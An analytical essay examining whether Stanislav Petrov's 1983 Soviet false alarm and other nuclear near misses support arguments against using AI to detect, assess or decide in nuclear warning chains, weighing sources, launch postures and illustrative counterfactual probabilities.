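# Nuclear near misses as evidence about AI in nuclear warning: selection, missing counts and survivorship

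## The argument from the 1983 false alarm, premise by premise

States with nuclear weapons watch for missile attacks with satellites, radars and computers, and this equipment has sometimes reported an attack when there was none. The best-known case, a Soviet false alarm in September 1983, has become a stock argument about artificial intelligence. Russian president Vladimir Putin used it on 1 October 2026 at the Valdai Discussion Club, a yearly forum on international affairs. He said that the system had registered the launch of five American missiles, and that any algorithm would have classed this as clear grounds for a retaliatory strike. An experienced officer suspected a fault and was right. The Russian television channel Zvezda reported the speech in *Путин вспомнил спасшего мир ракетчика Петрова в контексте угроз от ИИ* (2026).

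On the night of 26 September 1983, the computer processing data from Soviet early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, could not confirm the launches on the satellite's picture and told the higher command post that the alarm was false. No missiles came, and a commission of inquiry reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*).

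Before telling the story, Putin granted that people cannot match a machine's near-instant analysis. According to Life.ru's *Человек против алгоритма* (2026), he said that people instead have intuition and can make unobvious decisions that turn out to be right. He was discussing the spread of AI through the defence sector, where its decisions will carry more weight, according to Telyashev (2026), in *Путин вспомнил историю о советском ракетчике на фоне внедрения ИИ в ВПК*. Russian outlets differ on how strong a claim he then made. Zvezda reported him as saying that with an AI in Petrov's place things could have ended differently, possibly in full-scale nuclear war. Mamrov (2026), in *Путин, говоря об ИИ в армии, напомнил подвиг советского ракетчика Петрова*, reports that he said no AI could have found the error, and that he also asked the audience whether an AI could have reacted as the officer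 did. Claiming that an AI could have changed the outcome requires far less evidence than claiming that it would have, and people who retell the story often move between the two claims.

### Alarms, warning chains and launch postures

A warning chain is the sensors, computers, duty officers and command posts through which a report of a missile attack reaches a country's leaders. Podvig, who runs a research project on Russia's nuclear forces, describes four levels in the Soviet chain of 1983. Petrov was at the lowest, the satellite command centre Serpukhov-15 in the Kaluga region. The centre reported to the command post of the early-warning army, which added its own assessment and reported to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces. That centre reported to the command centre of the General Staff, the only one of the four with authority to start a response. An officer in Petrov's position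 supplies a judgment that people higher up weigh.

A false alarm is a warning of attack when there is no attack. It can come from faulty computers and communication links, from natural phenomena that satellites and radars misread, or from staff. Podvig describes a commander who ran an exercise on a live system without telling any superiors.

"Near miss" is a looser term. It means an event that did not lead to nuclear use but, on some account, could have. Two historians may therefore agree on every fact of an episode and still disagree about whether it was a near miss. Podvig counts as most dangerous the events that could plausibly have begun a chain leading to nuclear use, which are mostly false alarms and breaches of command procedure. He treats accidents with warheads separately because, he argues, even an accidental detonation would probably not have led to escalation in most cases.

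How much harm a false alarm can do depends on how a country plans to respond to a warning. Under *launch on warning*, it fires its missiles on sensor data alone, before any enemy warhead has exploded. Under *launch under attack*, it waits until it has confirmed the first detonations and fires while the attack is still under way. Under *retaliation after ride-out*, it absorbs the attack and fires with the forces that survive. Only launch on warning lets a false alarm start a war by itself, because the other two policies wait for detonations and a false alarm produces none. A country that waits for detonations may still respond to an alarm by preparing to launch. The Soviet leadership could do this by issuing the preliminary command, which made it technically possible to send a launch order but did not itself order a launch.

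At Valdai, Putin used the term *otvetno-vstrechny* strike, which in Russian military usage means a strike launched while the enemy's missiles are still in flight. Such a strike, if based only on a satellite signal, would have been launch on warning.

### What the human did, and what an AI might do

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before a system can carry it out. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes two looser arrangements: supervised autonomy, where a system performs a task on its own while a person oversees it, and full autonomy, where it runs for a time without supervision. In 1983, the computer had already passed the alarm up the chain automatically, and Petrov's part was to give the officers there his assessment of it. He approved nothing, although people often cite him as the model human in the loop.

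"AI in nuclear warning" is just as loose, so it helps to separate three jobs. An AI that *detects* turns raw sensor data into a report that a missile has been launched. An AI that *assesses* judges whether to believe such a report, using other sensors, the size of the supposed attack, the political situation and the equipment's history of faults. An AI that *decides* orders or carries out a launch. The US Department of Defense's plan for linking its forces' command systems has three similar pillars: sense, make sense and act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that AI is central to the "make sense" pillar, and that one of the plan's lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications.

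In 1983 a computer program detected the apparent attack and Petrov assessed the alarm. Nobody at Serpukhov-15 could decide on a launch. Putin's claim that any algorithm would have read the signal as an attack is true of at least one algorithm, the one that raised the alarm. That doesn't settle whether a different program, built to assess alarms, would have judged the alarm to be real. A rule that barred AI only from making launch decisions would also still allow Petrov's job to be automated.

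### Who uses the argument

Writers on military AI used the episode well before Putin did. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, called it a reminder of the risks of relying on complex systems in which errors are probably inevitable. Elsa Kania, then a specialist on Chinese military technology at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used the case more carefully than most. She called Petrov's decision a guess and a gut instinct, and thought that another officer might well have believed the system and reported an attack. She also set beside it two opposite cases, in which the people in the loop trusted the machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian passenger jet after the ship's radar and fire-control system had identified it as a fighter. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defence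 system was involved in two friendly-fire incidents.

Kania attributed this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. She concluded that having a person "in the loop" in name only is not enough, and noted that the US military had no full formal definition of the phrase. Her account is hard to reconcile with the popular version of the story. If another officer would have confirmed the alarm, the episode shows the value of having Petrov on duty that night but is much weaker evidence for human officers in general.

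A year later, Horowitz and colleagues gave a technical reason for this worry. They argued that automation is often brittle because a system built from if-then rules can only follow those rules, so it does badly in situations its designers did not foresee, while people can read an event in its wider context. They judged the machine learning of 2019 too immature to run without human control in nuclear operations, but that does not settle what to think of the much stronger systems of 2026. They also thought that automation, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable, reduce accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis.

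Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside were blunter in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They wrote that a Soviet counterstrike would probably have followed if Petrov had passed the warning on, and that the false alarm could have started a nuclear war if an AI had been in control.

Fujimoto and Benz, two researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, give the fullest recent version of the argument in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They worry that competition will push people out of military systems step by step, because commanders will see AI as faster and perhaps cheaper, and failing to adopt it may come to look irresponsible. They contrast this with the nuclear record, in which "sufficient human control was necessary to avoid worldwide nuclear war", and give Petrov as the prominent example. They read his report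 as an act of disobedience within a system that favoured protocol, and ask whether military AI can leave room for such disobedience. If the weapons are too dangerous to allow it, they say one must ask whether to build such systems at all. They also suggest that each country might be wise to insist that its adversaries keep people in control.

Chatham House, the London policy institute, makes a smaller claim about the incident. In its account, Petrov trusted his "gut feeling" and so calmed a situation that could have led to a preliminary command, which is one step before a launch order and still far from war.

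Governments have adopted something like the argument's conclusion. In November 2024 Joe Biden, then the US president, and Xi Jinping, the president of China, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The sentence about this in the White House's account of their meeting includes no reason and no mention of any incident. By the American account, Donald Trump and Xi went further two years later. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that the two had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His remark, as quoted in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), uses "SI" because the two governments had settled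 in September on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Bessent's remark, as quoted, mentions no near miss either. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The 2024 wording, "control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", is narrow and fairly strict, and it concerns AI that decides. The new wording, about humans taking part in any military decision, is much broader and could cover AI that assesses, but an officer who glances at a screen and agrees with it would count as taking part.

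Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, seven weeks after his Valdai speech. The three reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it and made no arms-control commitments. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) quotes passages on nuclear risk, none of which mentions 1983 or any other false alarm.

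### The five premises

People who cite Petrov rarely spell out the steps from one officer's report to a rule for AI. The full argument has five premises.

1. *The machine was wrong and the officer was right.* Nobody disputes that there was no attack. The argument needs slightly more than this, though, because an officer who was right by luck would be no model for anyone. Kania speaks of a guess, while Podvig lists reasons that Petrov gave afterwards, such as the oddity of an attack with so few missiles. The doubt here is about sources, since documents on Soviet incidents hardly exist and the account of Petrov's reasoning is his own.

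2. *Without the officer, nuclear use was likely.* This is what turns a correct report into a rescue. Fujimoto and Benz need it when they call human control necessary, and so does anyone who says that Petrov saved the world. The doubt is about counterfactual closeness, meaning how probable nuclear use would have been had one step gone differently, and Podvig thinks a catastrophic outcome was "extremely unlikely" given the further checks above Petrov and a Soviet procedure that waited for detonations.

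3. *The episode is typical of what human judgment does in warning chains.* One night in 1983 cannot support a general policy unless it stands for many others. The claim has to be that officers tend to catch false alarms, including the ones nobody wrote a book about. The doubt is about selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because they ended in a certain way and then drawing conclusions about what causes that ending, and it grows worse when nobody knows the denominator, the total number of alarms, reported or not, from which the known near misses are drawn.

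4. *The absence of nuclear war confirms this.* People have sat in warning chains for decades, false alarms have reached them, and no nuclear war has followed. It is natural to give the people some of the credit, although cautious launch postures and plain luck would leave the same peaceful record. The doubt is about what survivors can infer from having survived, and it includes the anthropic shadow, a proposed bias by which observers underestimate a catastrophe that would have left few or no observers.

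5. *An AI in the same place would have confirmed the alarm.* Putin's remark about "any algorithm" asserts this outright, and the point about brittleness in Horowitz and colleagues is the best-developed reason for believing it. It is the only premise about AI. The doubt is about transfer, because the satellite software of 1983 may be a poor guide to how a modern system would assess the same signal with other data to hand.

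### The weak and the strong conclusion

People draw two conclusions from these premises, often without distinguishing them. The weak conclusion is that human judgment can stop a false alarm. The strong conclusion is that replacing human judgment with AI would raise the risk of nuclear war.

The weak conclusion is only a claim about what is possible, so a single good case establishes it and the first premise is nearly sufficient. Even Podvig, who thinks that writers have somewhat exaggerated the danger of that night, accepts that Petrov's report contributed to the correct assessment. The conclusion gives a planner some reason to keep a person in the chain who can say that an alarm is false, but it doesn't establish how often that person would be right.

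The strong conclusion is a comparison, and a little arithmetic shows what it compares. Let *n* be the number of false alarms in some period, *h* the chance that a human assessor accepts a given false alarm as real, and *L* the chance that acceptance leads to a launch once everyone further up the chain has had their say. The expected number of launches from false alarms is then

*n* × *h* × *L*.

Let *a* be the chance that an AI in the assessor's place accepts a given false alarm. If nothing else changes and we consider only false alarms, the strong conclusion holds when *a* is larger than *h*.

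The 1983 episode bears on *h*, but only slightly. Assessors who accepted half of all false alarms as real would still reject one like Petrov's half the time, while assessors who accepted only one in a hundred would reject it 99 times in a hundred. So the episode favours the careful assessors over the careless ones by about two to one, without accounting for whether anyone would have retold the story had it gone differently. The claims that Petrov is typical and that decades without nuclear war confirm it are attempts to strengthen this evidence by bringing in all the other alarms. The episode offers no direct evidence about *a*, because no AI was assessing anything that night.

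An AI that helped read the sensors could also raise or lower *n*. Automation that gave leaders more time, as Horowitz and colleagues think it could, would lower *L*, while an AI that made senior officers more inclined to trust an alarm would raise it. *L* also depends heavily on launch posture. It may be large in a country that launches on warning, and if so, the choice of assessor matters a great deal. If a country actually waits for detonations, *L* is close to zero whether the assessor is an officer or a machine.

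## What happened in 1983, and whether war would have followed

The evidence is thin for the first two premises, that Petrov was right by more than luck and that nuclear use was likely without him. Podvig notes that anyone who writes about that night has almost no documents to go on and works from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

### Who the witnesses are

Colonel General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, heard Petrov's report and was the first to write about it publicly. A Russian military history journal published his memoir in 1993, and Podvig relies on it to describe the work of the commission of inquiry. Another Russian account, N. G. Zavaliy's 2003 history of Soviet missile and space defence, places the episode in July 1983, according to a 2022 post on the website of the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, which Podvig runs. The post suggests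 that the date may be an error. Zavaliy also reports a "stern conversation" between the defence minister and the system's chief designer.

Petrov is effectively the only source for what happened inside the control room. The American journalist David Hoffman wrote about him in the Washington Post in 1999, interviewed him in January 2006 and told his story in *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history of the arms race. Podvig's working paper cites the book and the interview. Podvig also discussed the episode with Hoffman and helped him prepare some of the book's materials. So when these accounts agree, it is partly because the same few people were talking to each other and to Petrov.

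Petrov is the only known witness to how fast the alarms came, what the console displayed, what he said on the telephone, why he decided as he did and how the investigators treated him. Votintsev's memoir separately supports his account of the false alarm, the high-level inquiry and the software fault. The new post says there is "absolutely no reason to doubt" Petrov's account, and nobody seems to have caught him in a lie. But he was describing a few frightening minutes many years later, to people who already knew the outcome.

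### The night in order

Soviet engineers had worked on Oko, the satellite system, since the early 1970s, but the military formally accepted it only in December 1982, nine months before the alarm. Podvig counts seven working satellites that September. Chatham House cites historians who count twelve that had already failed. The satellites flew long elliptical orbits and took turns watching the American missile fields for the heat of a launch.

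Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed what the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was probably seeing. It was almost 32,000 kilometres up, near the top of its orbit, and it viewed the missile base at Malmstrom, Montana, along a line that grazed the edge of the Earth. The Soviets had chosen this shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb reflected sunlight. When the alarm sounded, shortly after midnight at the bunker, the sun was directly beyond Malmstrom on the same line. High clouds over the base could then have acted as mirrors, sending far more light towards the satellite than clouds usually do, from a height where there was little air to dim it. To an infrared sensor, each bright patch would have looked like the hot exhaust of a rising missile.

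The three researchers call this a guess, though later writers tend to state it as fact. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently dedicated a satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic to watching the same missile fields from a second angle, which fits the guess. The guess also fits a September date better than Zavaliy's July date, because the sun lines up this way near the equinox. But the researchers assumed the September date from the start, so this shows only that their explanation is consistent with it.

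According to Podvig, the computer reported the first launch a few minutes before the others, which raised its warning to "missile attack". Petrov remembered a faster sequence. In Lavender Magazine's *A Word In Edgewise*, he describes a second siren a minute after the first, then reports of a third, fourth and fifth missile. The console showed the alarm's reliability as "highest".

That rating made him suspicious. He recalled that a real target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that it could have passed them all under those circumstances. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. According to Chatham House, readings from other satellites matched the warning. This is odd if the cause was a reflection that depended on one satellite's position, so the crew may have been looking at the same processed alarm twice.

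Operators could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, without the computer's interpretation. Podvig writes that the picture did not confirm the launches, whereas Chatham House says that poor weather prevented a visual check. A clear view with no missile in it would be evidence against an attack, but an obscured view would not be evidence either way.

The ground radars were similarly limited, because they could detect warheads only once these had risen above the horizon. They gave at most about 15 minutes' warning of an attack that the satellites might report 30 minutes ahead. For roughly the first half of the flight, then, an officer would expect the radars to show nothing whether or not the attack was real. Petrov recalled waiting 23 minutes after his report before he realised that nothing had happened, so he had probably made the report before the radars could have confirmed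 or ruled out an attack.

Petrov told the command centre of the early-warning army that he judged the alarm to be false. Podvig gives three reasons from Petrov's later account: a surprise attack was unlikely even in that tense year, an American attack would not consist of a few missiles, and the new system was known to raise false alarms. Chatham House adds that he assumed the missiles in a real attack would not all come from one base.

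These are good reasons, and they don't depend on hindsight. As an engineer who had been debugging the main computer for several weeks, Petrov also knew the machinery. He was on duty only because a colleague was ill, so luck played a part, mostly in putting him at the console and less in what he decided there.

Petrov's own estimate of the odds complicates this, because he later put the chance that the attack was real at about even. If he thought so at the time, he was choosing which error to risk when he reported a false alarm, rather than telling his superiors what he believed. If he wrongly dismissed a real attack, the leadership would lose some minutes of preparation, but the explosions would soon reveal the mistake. If he wrongly confirmed a false alarm, he would push the whole chain of command towards retaliating for an attack that hadn't happened. In a country that waits for detonations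 before retaliating, dismissing the alarm is the safer error even if the odds are 50/50. Petrov may not have reasoned this way, and the 50/50 figure may be a later gloss, but his report was defensible given what he knew, and the first premise requires only that.

Accounts of the aftermath differ. According to Votintsev, as cited by Podvig, the commission that reported to the minister of defence blamed the software. Forden and colleagues report that Petrov believed the investigators had tried to make him the scapegoat for equipment that had gone into service too early. Both may be true, since investigators can press an officer hard and still conclude that the software was at fault. Petrov said he received no medal because rewarding him for catching the fault would have meant punishing those responsible for it, including eminent scientists who had received billions for the system.

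### Withholding, disobeying and launching

Podvig found that the alarm went up automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff, so Petrov could not have withheld it. This contradicts a popular version of the story, in which he kept the alarm to himself. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that Petrov later reported having defied standard protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow.

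Podvig's version is more likely, though the "apparently" in it is needed. In 2000 he and his co-authors said only that automatic transmission was possible. They inferred this from Petrov's recollection that the General Staff seemed to be telephoning him for more information, so part of the case against the popular story comes from the same witness as the story. Podvig has since added accounts of how the warning system worked, including Zavaliy's, which indicate that alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly.

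Whether Petrov disobeyed is harder to establish, because nobody has published the rule he is said to have broken. His centre's job was to validate satellite warnings, which could include judging one to be false. Chatham House writes that he was obliged to inform his superiors and that he gave his judgment in spite of standard procedures, but he did inform them. Perhaps his instructions were to pass on the computer's classification without comment, or to confirm any alarm that had cleared its automatic checks. That would explain why he later spoke of defying protocol, and why he said in a 2013 interview that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have reported an attack. The only reprimand he remembered was for failing to write up the incident in the duty log, and Votintsev said that Petrov's correct actions had been noted. His supposed disobedience is therefore weak support for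 Fujimoto and Benz's argument about leaving room for insubordinate machines.

Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and in peacetime the equipment that carries launch orders could not physically execute one. Podvig adds in a Russian Nuclear Forces Project post that, as far as he knows, Petrov never claimed to have averted a nuclear war. He still credits Petrov with courage for calling his superiors to insist that a computer was wrong, when Petrov couldn't know what would follow if he kept quiet.

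### What lay between the alarm and a launch

Officers at any of the three command posts above Petrov's centre could have called the alarm false. In the late 1970s, the early-warning army's post called off a mistaken alarm that had already reached the General Staff.

If all three had believed the alarm, Podvig writes, the General Staff's duty officer was supposed to set up a conference call on a dedicated secure network. It is believed that the General Secretary, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff all had to be on it. The General Secretary almost certainly could not order a nuclear launch alone. If the participants agreed the threat was serious, they would send the preliminary command. Podvig thinks they might have done this fairly readily, because the command committed them to nothing irreversible.

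The General Staff would then wait for positive confirmation of the attack, which normally meant detecting nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could order a launch only after that, and they could still decline. One Soviet official told Podvig that they might not have retaliated for a single missile, or even a single detonation, if they took it for an accident.

The danger of waiting was that the first explosions would kill the people who had to give the order. Soviet designers responded by building reserve command posts and a system called Perimeter, in which special missiles would carry the launch command directly to the silos. The preliminary command gave at least one reserve post conditional authority to launch. Its crew first had to confirm that nuclear explosions had occurred and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central post were gone. Soviet officials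 discussed making this step fully automatic, the "Dead Hand" of Cold War legend, but Podvig reports that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the system never ran in that mode.

The Soviet preference for waiting dated from a dispute between missile designers in the late 1960s, when a high-level commission rejected launch on warning in favour of riding out an attack and then retaliating. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, so enough missiles would survive to strike back. Geography also worked against launch on warning. The United States had radars far forward and could check a satellite warning against them with time to spare, whereas Soviet radars were on Soviet soil and detected warheads late. Satellites could warn earlier, but a leader who wanted confirmation from a second kind of sensor still had to wait for the radars.

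In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began moving towards launch under attack. The change was expensive because missiles now had to take off while warheads were exploding nearby. By this account, though, the Soviet Union would still wait for detonations before launching.

Much of the evidence for this last point comes from one man, Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s. He wrote comments by hand in a copy of Podvig's book on Russian nuclear forces, and Podvig translated two of them in a 2019 post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project. In one, Khromov says that the order for an *otvetno-vstrechny* strike, the term Putin used at Valdai, could come only after the first nuclear explosions on the attacked country's territory. So Khromov used that term for launch under attack and *vstrechny* for launch on warning. Many writers use *otvetno-vstrechny*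 for both, which may partly explain why people disagree about Soviet policy.

For these reasons, Podvig thinks a catastrophe was extremely unlikely. He argues that even if nobody had recognised the alarm as false, the preliminary command was the most that could have followed.

### Blair's contrary view

Bruce Blair was an American authority on nuclear command who had served in the Strategic Air Command's airborne command post unit in the early 1970s. He thought the false alarm was the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. In a television interview, he said that if the top Soviet leaders had been told of an attack and given only a couple of minutes, they would have decided to retaliate.

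*Mad Fiction* (Blair 2014), a review of Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, argues that command systems were too weak for either superpower to risk absorbing an attack before retaliating, because a few weapons could kill its leaders or cut them off from their forces. Soviet political culture ruled out giving generals advance authority to launch, so the Soviets dug deep bunkers, built a system for automatic retaliation and followed the United States in adopting an "accident-prone" policy of launch on warning. Blair says doubts about all these measures grew until both sides preferred to strike first in a crisis.

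Podvig and Blair agree that Moscow feared decapitation but disagree about the purpose of its reserve command posts and command missiles. Podvig thinks they let the leaders wait before launching, because others could retaliate if the leaders were killed. Blair treats them as a desperate addition to a system already primed to fire early. Podvig also denies that the Soviet Union had either the capability or a plan for a first strike on American strategic forces. He cites a Soviet document based on the assumption that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Planners working on that assumption would have less reason to launch early.

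The politics of autumn 1983 are Blair's best evidence. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, had been head of the KGB in 1981, when he started a worldwide intelligence search for signs of an American first strike. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983 and announced a plan for space-based missile defence two weeks later. New American missiles were due in Europe. On 1 September, less than four weeks before the alarm, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that ground controllers had confused with an American reconnaissance plane, killing all 269 people aboard. Soviet leaders had good reason to fear an attack, and the shootdown had just shown that their chain of command could badly misread a radar track.

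Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general who knew Andropov well, thought the danger was that the Soviet leadership would decide to attack first because the Americans might. A rule of waiting for detonations before retaliating would not protect against that, because it would not apply to a first strike.

Tension makes an attack more believable, but it also makes officers more aware of the consequences of a mistake. Soviet planners expected nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war, and Podvig thinks this helped people dismiss alarms that came outside those conditions. September 1983 was tense, but the two countries weren't fighting, and Petrov could still find a sudden American strike implausible.

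### How good the evidence is on each side

Podvig writes that there is no evidence that the higher command centres were prepared to treat the alarm as real, or that the General Staff was considering acting on it. That would be a strong point if the archives were open, but he also says there are almost no documents, so papers showing a frightened General Staff would be missing even if it had been frightened.

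Podvig's evidence about procedure is better. Besides Khromov's notes, he can cite a 2003 book on nuclear command by Valery Yarynich, and he found nothing in a large collection of Soviet papers that contradicted what Khromov told him. But Khromov had worked in weapons programmes and arms control, so he could say what the designers intended but was less well placed to say what Andropov would have done at one in the morning. Podvig grants that the system technically allowed true launch on warning, so leaders could have set aside the rule of waiting for detonations, even if no one could skip the preliminary command.

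The procedure may also have been different in 1983. Podvig describes leaders sending the preliminary command from portable terminals, known as nuclear suitcases, but these came into service only in 1985. On the night of the alarm, leaders would have needed another way to send it. The shift to launch under attack was still in progress in 1983, so practice could easily have differed from written procedure.

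Podvig's confidence has varied. In 2000, Forden and colleagues, including Podvig, called the incident "all but disastrous" and wrote that the arrangements for authorising a launch at the time were unclear. Two years later, Podvig interviewed Khromov about Soviet strategy. In the 2022 post, he calls it certain that someone would have recognised the alarm as false. A paragraph later, he makes the more defensible claim that "we simply don't know" what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm or kept silent.

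Blair's case has larger gaps. The detailed evidence in his review is American. It consists of declassified studies of decapitation and the testimony of General Lee Butler, a former commander of US strategic forces, that the planning system pushed presidents towards launching before the first warhead arrived. Blair gives no Soviet source for the claim that Moscow copied this policy. He even calls launch on warning impractical for the United States, since submarine missiles might destroy Washington before anyone could reach the president.

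Podvig is the better source on how the Soviet system was supposed to work. Neither of them has much evidence about how Soviet leaders would have behaved if told that missiles were coming.

### Petrov's effect in numbers

"Close to war" can mean that few steps remained or that the remaining steps were likely, and often only one of these is true. Counterfactual closeness concerns likelihood, specifically how probable nuclear use would have been if one step in the episode had gone differently and everything before it had stayed the same. The question has no answer unless the alternative is specified. Petrov, for example, could have confirmed the alarm or said nothing, and silence would presumably have been less dangerous.

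For Petrov's report, the probability of a launch if he confirms the alarm is the counterfactual closeness. His effect is that figure minus the probability of a launch if he reports the alarm as false:

*effect* = P(launch | confirmed) − P(launch | reported false).

Each probability is the product of the chances of five steps. The army's command post has to accept the alarm, then the Air Defence Forces' centre, then the General Staff. The leaders then have to issue the preliminary command and, finally, order a launch before any detonation. Each number below is the chance of a step given that all the earlier ones have happened. The values are illustrative attempts to put Podvig's and Blair's views into numbers, since neither has published such figures. For simplicity, Petrov's report changes only the chance of the first step.

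| Step | Podvig's view | Blair's view |
|---|---|---|
| Army command post accepts the alarm, if Petrov confirms it | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Army command post accepts the alarm, if Petrov reports it as false | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Air Defence Forces' centre accepts it | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| General Staff accepts it and calls the leaders | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Leaders issue the preliminary command | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Leaders order a launch before any detonation | 0.01 | 0.9 |
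| **Launch, if Petrov confirms** | 0.000135 | 0.415 |
| **Launch, if Petrov reports a false alarm** | 0.0000045 | 0.026 |
| **Petrov's effect** | 0.00013 | 0.39 |

With Podvig's values, the probability that confirming the alarm leads to a launch is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.01, or about one in 7,400. With Blair's values, it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about two in five. The estimated effect of Petrov's decision is therefore about 3,000 times as large with Blair's values as with Podvig's.

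Most of that gap comes from the last step, the wait for detonations. Replacing Podvig's value for that step with Blair's 0.9 raises Petrov's effect ninetyfold, to about 1.2 per cent. The other differences combined account for a factor of about 33. Even if each command post accepted a confirmed alarm nine times in ten, Podvig's values for the last two steps would keep the chance of a launch below half a per cent.

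The comparison is less lopsided for the preliminary command. If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, the leaders would have issued it about once in 74 times on Podvig's values and nearly half the time on Blair's. So Chatham House's modest claim about the preliminary command is plausible on either view. The command itself would have carried some risk, because it unlocked the system when its operators were most afraid.

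Blair's column matters even to a reader who finds Podvig more convincing. If Podvig's picture has a 90 per cent chance of being right and Blair's has 10 per cent, Petrov's effect is 0.9 × 0.00013 + 0.1 × 0.39, or about 4 per cent, nearly all of it from the possibility that Podvig is wrong. At 99 to 1 it is still about 0.4 per cent, 30 times Podvig's own figure. Holding that catastrophe was extremely unlikely therefore requires extreme confidence about how the Soviet leadership would have behaved, and two marginal notes and a book can't support that much confidence.

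A 4 per cent chance of nuclear war is terrifying, but it is far from "likely". The chance does not exceed one half in either column. It would do so only if the leaders would have launched on warning and nearly every officer in the chain of command would have believed an alarm of five missiles raised by a new and unreliable satellite system. The second premise, as usually stated, is therefore poorly supported. A weaker version, that Petrov's report removed a risk worth worrying about, is much easier to accept.

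These figures compare two reports but don't show what another officer would have done. If a replacement would have confirmed the alarm with probability *h*, having Petrov on duty lowered the risk by *h* times the effect of his report. Petrov believed his colleagues would have reported an attack, which implies that *h* is near one, but this is one man's opinion of people who never faced the choice.

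The last value in the table depends on launch posture, and Russia's stated posture has changed. Since 2020 its nuclear doctrine has listed reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions for nuclear use, and the 2024 version also covers massive attacks by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects that this is partly meant to keep adversaries guessing and that the basic procedure has changed little, because Russia's geography still leaves its leaders little time. But he writes that an actual move to launch on warning would definitely make false alarms more dangerous.

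## Disputed details in other famous near misses

Five other near misses often come up alongside Petrov's: an American false alarm in 1979, a Norwegian research rocket in 1995, a NATO exercise in November 1983, and two incidents from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one on a Soviet submarine and one at an American missile base on Okinawa. In each case, the best-known detail is less well supported than the rest of the story.

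### The exercise data of November 1979

Robert Gates, a former CIA director who had served on President Jimmy Carter's National Security Council staff, told the popular version in his 1996 memoir *From the Shadows*. He had heard it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. In this account, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, called him at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked for confirmation and told Odom to check that the bombers were taking off. Odom called back and raised the figure to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Brzezinski had not woken his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. Gates added that someone had put exercise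 tapes into the computer.

The tapes suggest that the call came on 9 November 1979, when a simulated mass attack appeared on the live screens of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) gives the same date. The Archive, a research institute that obtains and publishes declassified documents, has since suggested that the story may combine two alarms.

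The main problem is the hour, because the simulated attack appeared in mid-morning, Washington time. Another false alarm, which officials blamed on a faulty chip, began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). The National Security Archive has also published Odom's comment on that night's conference call, "I monitored the call last night – eerie". The hour and Odom's part therefore fit June 1980, although the tapes fit November 1979.

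The story may also include details from a third night. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre put Odom on a conference call about a missile that a West Coast radar had reported with high confidence and that was predicted to land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had actually picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski that the duty officer should technically have started a higher-level call that included Brzezinski. The officers had considered doing so. Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

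Published sources disagree on the date of the call. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe*, from late November 2019, dates it to 9 November 1979. In an almost identical text dated December, Kimball gives 3 June 1980. Brzezinski himself gave 19 November 1979 in a 2013 interview, according to WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*.

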